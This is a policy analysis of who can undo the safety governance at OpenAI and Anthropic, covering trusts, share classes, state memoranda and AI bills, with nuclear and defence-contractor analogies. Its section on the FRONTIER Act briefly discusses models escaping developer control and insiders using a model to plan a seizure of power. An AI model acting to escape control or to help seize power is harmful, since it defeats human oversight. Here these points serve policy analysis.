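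A listing would also add outside scrutiny, because securities law would force OpenAI to publish far more about its finances, its directors' interests and its risks. *OpenAI Report Card* lists deals that would attract attention, including a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman held shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing. More investors would also meet the ownership threshold for suing over how a PBC balances its interests, though most would presumably sue for more profit rather than more caution.

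### Who could undo the arrangement?

The four questions about durability have different answers for each part of the arrangement.

| Rule | Who can change it? | Whose outside consent? | Whom must they tell? | Who can enforce it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's right to appoint directors | The Foundation's board, which can give up its Class N shares | Nobody's | California, 21 days ahead, for a change of control or a charter amendment that removes the right | The Foundation; the attorneys general, if its directors breach their duties |
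| Mission-only safety decisions | OpenAI Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval | Arguably California's, under the memorandum | The public, once OpenAI Group files the amendment; California, 21 days ahead, if it changes the mission | Stockholders; the attorneys general |
| The committee's power to halt a release | The Foundation's board; OpenAI Group must also agree to change the contract | Arguably California's | California, in advance, if the committee's authority changes; promptly, if the contract does | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
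| The memorandum | OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general together | California's | Nobody else | Either party, in San Francisco's Superior Court |

Nine of eleven directors are on both the company's board and the Foundation's, so the company's directors can mostly give themselves the Foundation's approval, which leaves the attorneys general as the real outside parties.

The requirement for California's consent is firmest for the memorandum itself, which has no expiry date and ends only if OpenAI and the state both agree in writing. That is stronger than most of the American rules on military command. The president, for example, could move atomic bombs to the armed forces by signing an order under the statute.

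For most other changes, California gets advance notice but has no veto. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a cut in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include every material fact, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study it. If Bonta objected, he would have to go to court quickly and persuade a judge to block the change. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, and Jennings has said her office is not shy about going to court.

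If six of the Foundation's directors wanted to end the committee's power to halt releases, they could vote to narrow its authority, and the two boards could then rewrite the contract between them. The memorandum states that the committee "will continue to have" this power, but the same paragraph requires the Foundation to give notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that changes are possible. California would rely on the "will continue to have" wording, and OpenAI would rely on the notice requirement. The public might hear nothing in the meantime, because the memorandum does not require either side to publish the notices.

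The memorandum constrains the Foundation least on the most important decision, whether to give up the Class N shares, which it leaves "in the control of" the Foundation's board. The appointment right and the list of actions that need the Foundation's approval last only while it holds those shares. Charity law offers some protection, because directors who gave up control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars for too little could be sued. They could argue in response that they got a good price, or that the money would serve the mission better.

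Before 2025 OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI and receive the profits above the cap. Those promises lapsed once the nonprofit's board, the investors and Microsoft wanted a new deal and the attorneys general chose not to fight it. Obsolete argued that the law should have stopped the conversion unless OpenAI proved that converting served the mission, and that the attorneys general made a political choice in allowing it. Politics can also strengthen the attorneys general's check on OpenAI. Without them, the nonprofit would probably have lost control altogether, and OpenAI would have had no reason to write the safety clause into its charter.

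A future attorney general could agree to end or replace the memorandum without a public hearing or a judge's approval. OpenAI could offer benefits such as jobs, tax revenue and donations in return. Its executives privately suggested during the negotiations that the company might leave California, according to The Wall Street Journal, although Altman says he promised Bonta not to threaten to leave if the state sued. The memorandum requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there, subject to its directors' duties and the Foundation's ability to advance the mission.

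Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, claimed that the restructuring kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". That is fair compared with Meta or SpaceX, where a founder can outvote everyone else. OpenAI has a written duty to put safety first, a committee that has delayed models, and two state attorneys general with a right to information. The critics are also right that the Foundation is a weak check on the company while the same nine people run both. Which view describes OpenAI better depends largely on the attorneys general, whose power over it comes from its origins as a charity. They have no such power over xAI, Meta or Anthropic, which has been a for-profit company from the start.

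## Can Anthropic's owners override the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic has no attorney general supervising it as a charity, so it relies mainly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who elect most of the company's directors. Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, outside investors have had too few votes to override the Trust. The seven co-founders cannot override the Trust alone, but they apparently can with employees' votes.

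### A trust without beneficiaries

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it made an economic argument that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public cannot, and only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic thought AI's effects on the public might be larger than those of any earlier technology. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to weigh those effects but did not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. Anthropic meant the Trust to be a new kind of stockholder that could vote on directors but had no financial stake in the company.

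Most trusts hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Delaware also allows a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. The Trust shares the company's aim of balancing profit against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that five trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

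The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only it holds. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors, at first one of five, then two, then three. It also entitles them to advance notice of some major decisions. The trustees cannot halt a model or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can act only through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

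Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information, or because the request would clearly take unreasonable expense or effort. So the company first judges what the trustees may see, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's board makes the final decision on the staff and services it reasonably needs.

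A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so its founding document has to name someone who can. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement gave this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. The Trust is supposed to check these same parties, and they would have much more reason to sue trustees who slowed the company down than trustees who never objected to anything.

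### The failsafe in the earlier charters

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and did not want to make a mistake permanent, so it included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required vote would rise over time, as the company gained experience with the Trust and its models became more powerful.

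Anthropic did not at first publish the size of the supermajority. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had any power. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to reach the threshold. If so, the trustees might avoid upsetting them even if the investors never used the failsafe. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy and did not argue that the Trust should have unlimited power, since somebody might need to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately.

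He then got the charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on AI Lab Watch. The charter gave stockholders two ways to approve a change to the Trust's stock.

| | Until a year after the Trust's powers were fully phased in | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by separate groups | A majority of the founders' common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
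| One vote of all voting stock, leaving out Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, and Series A was Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021. Voting by groups gave the founders a veto over that method. If their holdings were about equal then, as they are now, the founders' consent would have required four of the seven under the lower threshold and six under the higher one. Both methods excluded non-voting preferred stock, so a technology company could not use it to help remove the Trust.

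The charter also required at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five, to approve an amendment to the Trust's stock. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, an amendment needed the votes of at least two of those three.

The charter gave Class T its power over board seats, but the trust agreement determined who held Class T and how they could use it. Without amending the charter, stockholders who could rewrite that agreement might be able to replace the trustees or restrict how they voted. Stein-Perlman concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from the agreement, which was not public.

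The date when the Trust's powers were fully phased in also depended partly on the company. A comment on AI Lab Watch's analysis quoted a clause that set the date at 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Stein-Perlman put the date in November 2024, which would mean the higher thresholds applied from November 2025.

### Directors who arrived late

The Trust was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, until May 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) supports his appointment but says the Trust probably missed its deadline.

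Stein-Perlman reads the charter as allowing the Trust to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. The Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted that Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That was about 17 months after the Trust could have had a majority.

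Anthropic had publicly promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years of 2023, and it met that promise with more than a year to spare. A slow search for good directors could also plausibly explain the delay. Still, the trustees had only part of their intended influence for two years while Anthropic grew very quickly, and nothing in the design forced anyone to fill the seats on time.

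### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and earlier investors | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
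| T | The Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Class N stock keeps large suppliers from gaining votes when they invest. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reported that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies had agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the offering. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

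Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the founders' control cannot be diluted. The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so four people can carry any general stockholder vote.

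This is less concentrated than control of SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone has most of the votes. Dario Amodei needs three of his six co-founders to agree with him, but one of the six is his sister and all of them work for a company he runs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that each "continuing founder" has one vote. If founders lose their vote when they leave the company, three votes would be enough once two of the seven had left, and a chief executive who could push out a co-founder could also remove a possible opponent from the LLC.

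The founders hold a much larger share of Anthropic's votes than of its stock. The revised prospectus attributed about 1.7 billion Class A shares to the seven founders, including some options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. Anthropic expected to have about 13.1 billion shares after the offering, so the founders' stake is roughly 13%. Those shares add to the founders' Class F votes, giving them about 57% of the total even if every other share could vote.

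Anthropic explains this arrangement by describing its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who wanted faster growth or a merger could not force either on the company. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to raise the share price, though a larger company would also let them give more.

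UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, drawing on CNBC, reported Anthropic's warnings to investors that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other stockholders, and that their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objected that public stockholders have to take the founders' fitness on faith. It also noted that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not part of the LLC.

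### Does the Trust choose four directors or three?

Anthropic's board has seven directors, so four votes are a majority. Reports have disagreed about whether the Trust elects four directors outright or elects three and chooses the seventh jointly with others. According to the prospectus's cover page, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls one of these seats "trickier" than the others. Both descriptions suggest that the Trust does not fully control the fourth seat, but neither identifies who else has a say.

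The difference would matter most in a vote to dismiss the chief executive. If the Trust elects four directors, they could outvote the other three, whom the founders can elect with their 50.1%. If it elects only three, they would need the joint director's vote. And if the founders had to approve the joint director, they could refuse every candidate and leave the seat empty. The board would then be split three to three, and a motion to dismiss Amodei would fail.

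In either case, the founders cannot use their ordinary votes to remove the Trust's directors, because Class F votes only on directors outside Class T. This constrains them more than a founder at Meta or SpaceX, who could replace opposing directors after losing a board vote.

Like SpaceX, Anthropic qualifies for Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, in its case because the Trust elects most of the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and its president, on the board's nominating committee, which Nasdaq would otherwise reserve for independent directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

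### How the founders and employees can overrule the trustees

The old failsafe counted votes of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they go public, so it could not have survived the listing unchanged. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus, the Trust can still be overruled, but now by the founders acting together with the employees who hold Class E stock.

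thezvi's summary does not give the vote required, which affects how easily the founders could win it. If a simple majority of Class E were enough, the founders would have to persuade only the holders of half the employees' votes. At 85% of Class E, a fairly small group of worried employees could stop them. Founder LLC's own rule matters too. If four of the seven can commit the Class F share to an override, the founders' consent is easier to obtain than it was under the higher threshold in the old charter, when six would probably have had to agree.

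Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has promised to give shares away has less to lose personally if a safety decision hurts the share price. But early employees have the largest stakes, so they can make the largest pledges, and they have probably known the founders longest. Every holder also works for the company whose leaders would be asking for the vote.

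OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, so they threatened to leave unless Sam Altman came back. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, then his co-founders and the employees who supported him could instead use a legal procedure to take away the Trust's power.

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. This was reassuring for investors because it meant the board could not easily destroy the company, but the same limit on the board is a problem for anyone who wants the Trust to restrain the founders.

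Somebody should arguably be able to overrule the trustees, because they choose their own successors, nobody elects them, and they might become careless or fall under the influence of a rival or a government. The law scholars Fried and Reiter defended the investors' earlier override power on related grounds, as Fortune reported in June 2026. But under the new arrangement, the people who can correct the Trust are the ones it supervises.

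### Who can weaken the Trust?

Which groups have the votes to make or stop a change depends on how the Trust would be weakened. In the table, a group "can block" a change if its refusal is enough to stop it, and "can act alone" if it can make the change without anyone else.

| Way to weaken the Trust | Founders | Outside investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule it with the employees' votes | Can block | Neither | Neither |
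| Amend the charter or merge in the ordinary way | Can block | Neither | Can block, if their directors are a majority and hold firm |
| Change the trust agreement with the trustees' consent | Can block, if a majority of stockholders must agree | Neither | Can block |
| Fill the other board seats with the Trust's opponents | Can act alone | Neither | Neither |
| Choose timid trustees | Neither | Neither | Can act alone |

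Outside investors have no power over the Trust in any row of the table. If one fund bought every Class A share that the founders do not own, it would have about 43% of the votes. Its only options would be to sell its shares, complain in public, or sue if the directors broke the law.

Directors loyal to the Trust could refuse to propose an ordinary charter amendment, and the Trust, as the only holder of Class T, would have a separate vote on any amendment that harmed its special rights. An override therefore has to use either the trust agreement or a charter term that ends Class T's power once the founders and employees have voted. The Trust could not block either route by its refusal alone.

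The Trust could keep all its legal power and still stop restraining the company, because of how its trustees are chosen. They serve one-year terms and pick their successors after consulting the company. A chief executive on good terms with the trustees could influence their choices for years without ever asking for a vote. Anthropic's directors might notice, but the founders would have no reason to complain.

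The first table row depends on employees' willingness to refuse. The company employed about 5,300 people in September 2026, and many joined because of its reputation for safety. If the founders tried to overrule the Trust after it had objected to a plainly dangerous model, some employees would probably vote against them, and the attempt would be public. An override is most likely to succeed in a less clear-cut dispute, where the trustees acted on information that most employees could not see.

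### Do the founders protect the Trust?

Before the listing, the obvious threat to the Trust came from investors. Anthropic needed enormous sums for computing, and an investor might have demanded changes to the Trust in return for funding. Class F removes much of that threat because no outside coalition can outvote the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) grants that this could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, while leaving authority with a small group whose judgements could shape Claude for years.

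Class F protects the Trust only while the founders remain committed to it. It helps the trustees when the founders disagree with investors about safety, but it helps the founders in a dispute with the trustees. A check that depends on the founders' approval would do little against misuse by insiders, because the founders are the people it would need to check.

Class F and Class E both end once most of the co-founders have gone. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, since the founders and employees could no longer overrule it, but he expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. The 2023 design made the Trust harder to override as the technology became more powerful, whereas the 2026 design makes its independence depend on founders leaving, which has no particular connection to what the models can do.

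When Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile buyer would then need to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. These staggered terms would make little difference while the Trust still elects most of the directors, because the buyer could not win those seats. They would matter more if Class T had also lapsed, a possibility Anthropic planned for to "preserve long-term flexibility", according to the filing. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of Class T, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Those rules leave directors a lot of discretion, so they would be a poor substitute for independent trustees.

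The Trust also faces financial pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing power and infrastructure, of which about $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 2026. It must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. If directors halted a major model, the company would therefore lose the model's revenue while most of the costs continued.

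Anthropic is in a better position to survive such a pause than OpenAI was in 2023. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before the offering raised more, so no single investor could leave it short of money within a week. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who gets to say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The directors whom the Trust elects have the clearest right to, and the company has enough cash for them to do so for a while. They would have to persuade employees as well as outvote executives.

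People also disagree about whether the trustees are the right people for the job. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its recent appointments fit that description. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, is a scholar of law and international affairs. When he became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust's job as choosing directors and advising the company on AI's benefits and risks. People with such backgrounds may be good at judging executives but may need help judging whether a test result is alarming.

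### A safety promise that the board could rewrite

The Trust's voting rules did not protect Anthropic's best-known safety promise. The Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company needed before training or releasing more dangerous models, and earlier versions committed it to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

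Under the policy's amendment rule, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The board did not need the Trust's consent. Directors appointed by the Trust were not yet a majority, because Narasimhan did not join until April. If the Trust had filled its seats as soon as the charter allowed, its directors could have decided the matter, but nobody can know whether they would have voted differently.

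Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful lab stops while others continue, less careful labs may set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It took a similar position in its prospectus, where by thezvi's reading it unilaterally offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This is a serious argument, and someone who accepts it might think the old promise was a mistake. But the promise was supposed to bind Anthropic when stopping would hurt the company, and the board removed it at such a time.

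Writing the pause into the charter would have made it much harder to remove, especially if amending it required a supermajority. It would also have made mistakes harder to correct, and a rule written in 2023 about the models of 2026 would probably have contained some. Leaving the promise out of the charter also makes it easier to restore. If directors loyal to the Trust now have a majority, they could restore it at a single meeting, and neither the founders' 50.1% nor the investors' votes would count.

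### Four questions for Anthropic

| Rule | Who can change it? | Whose outside consent? | Whom must they tell? | Who can enforce it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust's right to elect directors | The board and stockholders with the Trust's consent; or the founders and employees without it | Nobody's, if the founders and employees agree | The public, through securities filings | The Trust, as a stockholder; other stockholders |
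| The trust agreement | The trustees and stockholders; or the founders and employees | Nobody's, if the founders and employees agree | The public, if the change is important to investors | Anthropic and large, long-standing stockholders, under the 2023 terms |
| The founders' 50.1% | The board and stockholders, with Founder LLC's consent | The Trust's, if its directors are a majority | The public, through securities filings | Founder LLC and other stockholders |
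| The Responsible Scaling Policy | A majority of the board | Nobody's | The Trust beforehand; the public when the new version appears | Probably nobody, though investors could sue over false statements about it |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, nine of whom also run OpenAI's business. The trustees' consent therefore counts fully as outside consent, but Anthropic's founders and employees can act without it. Review under OpenAI's agreement with California is less independent, because the reviewers inside the company are mostly the people under review, but OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

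Listing has improved the answer to the third question most. As a private company, Anthropic could keep the trust agreement to itself, and outsiders had to request the charter from Delaware to learn the thresholds. A listed company has to report a charter amendment promptly, usually within four business days if it had not already announced the proposal to stockholders. It has to report directors' arrivals and departures on a similar deadline. If the founders and employees took away the Trust's power, the public would find out within days, but the vote would already be over.

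Listing also lets many more investors sue over how the board balances profit against the company's mission, since owning $2 million of stock is now enough. The Trust may not qualify, because its Class T stock has no economic rights and probably no market value. It could still sue if the company ignored its right to elect directors. For most other failures of the mission, the right to sue would belong to investors, who bought their shares after Anthropic warned them that its mission could cost them money.

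## What can bind a lab's owners from outside?

Anthropic's founders can overrule its Trust if enough employees agree, and nine people who run OpenAI also hold most of the seats on the Foundation that reviews them. A government could make these internal checks harder to undo by letting a lab operate only if it kept them. None of the main AI laws does this yet, but governments have imposed similar conditions on the private owners of nuclear plants and defence contractors, and Denmark imposes them on the foundations that control some of its largest companies.

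### What AI law requires in December 2026

| Rule | In force | Does it fix who holds which power inside a lab? | Must anyone outside approve a governance change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No; the lab describes its own governance | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No; a closely held lab also reports who owns it | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | No; an auditor compares the lab with its own framework | No |
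| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Not directly; a voluntary code asks for separate roles | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Partly; it asks for an independent board committee | No |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the governance practices that put it into effect. If a lab wrote a safety committee's veto into its framework and ignored it, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 doesn't require a veto, and a lab that abolishes one only has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can also keep its stricter promises out of the framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

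New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, including ownership details if the company is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The department must approve anyone who wants to take control of a New York bank, but the act gives it no power to refuse a lab's owner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act gives the department broad rulemaking authority, so it might try to go further, but a lab could reply that a disclosure law doesn't authorise a veto over its ownership.

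Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A lab's framework must address internal governance and the risks of internal use, among other subjects (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so the auditor could discover that a lab had bypassed its safety committee. But the auditor checks whether the lab complied with its own rules, so a lab whose framework gave the chief executive sole command could pass every year.

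Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who certifies and audits AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. The legislature passed neither in 2025. Better auditors would make what a lab says about itself more reliable, but neither bill addressed who inside the lab can overrule whom.

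The European Union comes closest to describing a division of power. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code's safety chapter asks a company to have a supervisory board or similar body oversee risk, executives manage it, and someone who does not also run research or product work monitor it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But each signatory chooses who fills these roles and can reassign them without asking the Commission first.

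The White House accord has a similar structure and no legal force. Its signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will set the standards together and that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company therefore picks its own auditor. The committee also depends on who elects the board, and at SpaceX that is Elon Musk.

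A company that broke the accord by falsely claiming in public to have outside audits might still face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, or a suit from investors if it is listed. Either action would punish the false claim, so a company could avoid both by announcing that it was leaving the accord. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

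### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require an annual outside audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, as in Illinois. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework and governance are *adequate*, including for models they use only in-house. The organisation would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months and could recommend corrections.

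This second review could apply to a lab that gave its chief executive sole command, because the reviewer could call that arrangement inadequate. But the review would come after the fact, and a lab would have 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish a justification.

The bill's registration rules have a similar limit. A large developer would need a current disclosure statement to develop or run a frontier model and would have to renew it when ownership changed, but the new owner would not need government approval. A privately held lab would have to name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, while a publicly traded lab would name only those with 50% or more. If "interest" means stock rather than votes, Anthropic would not have to name its founders, who own roughly 13% of the shares and control most of the votes.

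I think the bigger gap is in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a model that helps make certain weapons, that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes its developer's control, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An executive who closely supervised a model while using it to plan a seizure of power might not meet any of these conditions until the plan involved a weapon. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

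Other proposals would let the government stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It probably would not cover an unreleased model used only by insiders, and it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

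Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Under the draft, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could block a model's release or use only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington. Involving a judge makes it harder for an administration to use this power against a company it dislikes, but also makes the power slower to use. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

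Whether federal law should override state AI laws is one of the main points of dispute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and a power to block releases while overriding state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state law made it harmful on balance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state rules survive, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December. The SAFE AI Act, which three other members outlined in November, would also set a minimum that states could exceed. It would include what Representative Jacobs called "targeted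 emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal goes furthest in principle. It would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out that the bill even leaves nationalisation open as an option.

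Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027, by Lau and colleagues' count. Both are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a licensing law would need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### Nuclear licences that owners cannot sell

Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, but the plants cannot change hands freely. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids the transfer of a plant's licence, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control", unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents in writing. Without the word "indirectly", a buyer could avoid this rule by buying the licence holder's parent company.

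In 2021 Exelon planned to spin off its nuclear plants into a separate company, Constellation. The plants would keep their crews, and Exelon's stockholders would initially own both companies. Exelon still needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which examined whether the new company would have the money and skill to run the reactors and eventually dismantle them. The commission approved the plan in November 2021, and the companies split in February 2022. A company that skips this step risks losing its licence and being fined more than $300,000 a day for each violation.

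A nuclear licence can also fix part of a company's management structure. Each reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which under NRC rules have a section on "administrative controls" covering organisation, management, review and audit. If the specifications put a named role in charge of the control room, the owner needs a licence amendment to give that authority to someone else. This is the closest model I know of for a legally protected division of power inside a private company that runs a dangerous technology.

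In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) loosened this protection by telling plant owners that they could move some administrative requirements, including those on internal safety review committees, from the technical specifications in their licences to their quality assurance programmes. An owner can change a quality assurance programme without prior approval unless the change reduces its commitments. Changes that do must be submitted to the NRC, but they count as accepted if it doesn't respond within 60 days. The NRC had sensible reasons, since amending a licence over minor paperwork wasted everyone's time. But the move also shows how a protected rule can become easier to change without anyone abolishing it.

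Owners have also reorganised companies before the regulator responded. In 1980 the United States Radium Corporation, which had a contaminated site in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, put its other businesses under a new parent company and left the site with a subsidiary called Safety Light. In 1989 the NRC ordered the parent and its other subsidiaries to help deal with the contamination, arguing that the company had transferred control without the NRC's consent. The companies fought the order for years, and the site joined the federal Superfund list of hazardous sites in 2005. The consent rule gave the NRC a legal claim against the rest of the group, but it did not produce a timely clean-up.

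Finally, the regulator has to be independent of whoever wants the change. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause.

### Owners who keep the profits and lose the votes

A foreign company that buys an American defence contractor creates a problem similar to the one a powerful founder creates. The government wants the contractor to keep working, but does not want the owner to have access to secrets. Under a Defense Department rule, 32 CFR 117.11, the contractor can keep its security clearance only if it reduces the foreign owner's influence to the government's satisfaction. One of the strictest ways to do this is a proxy agreement.

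Under a proxy agreement, a contractor's owner keeps its shares and its right to the profits but gives its voting rights to proxy holders, who are American citizens with security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must approve them, and they run the contractor as if they owned it. The agreement can leave the owner a say in a few decisions, such as selling or merging the business, taking on certain debts or filing for bankruptcy. If the owner interferes in other decisions, the agency can withdraw the contractor's clearance, and the contractor can then no longer win classified work.

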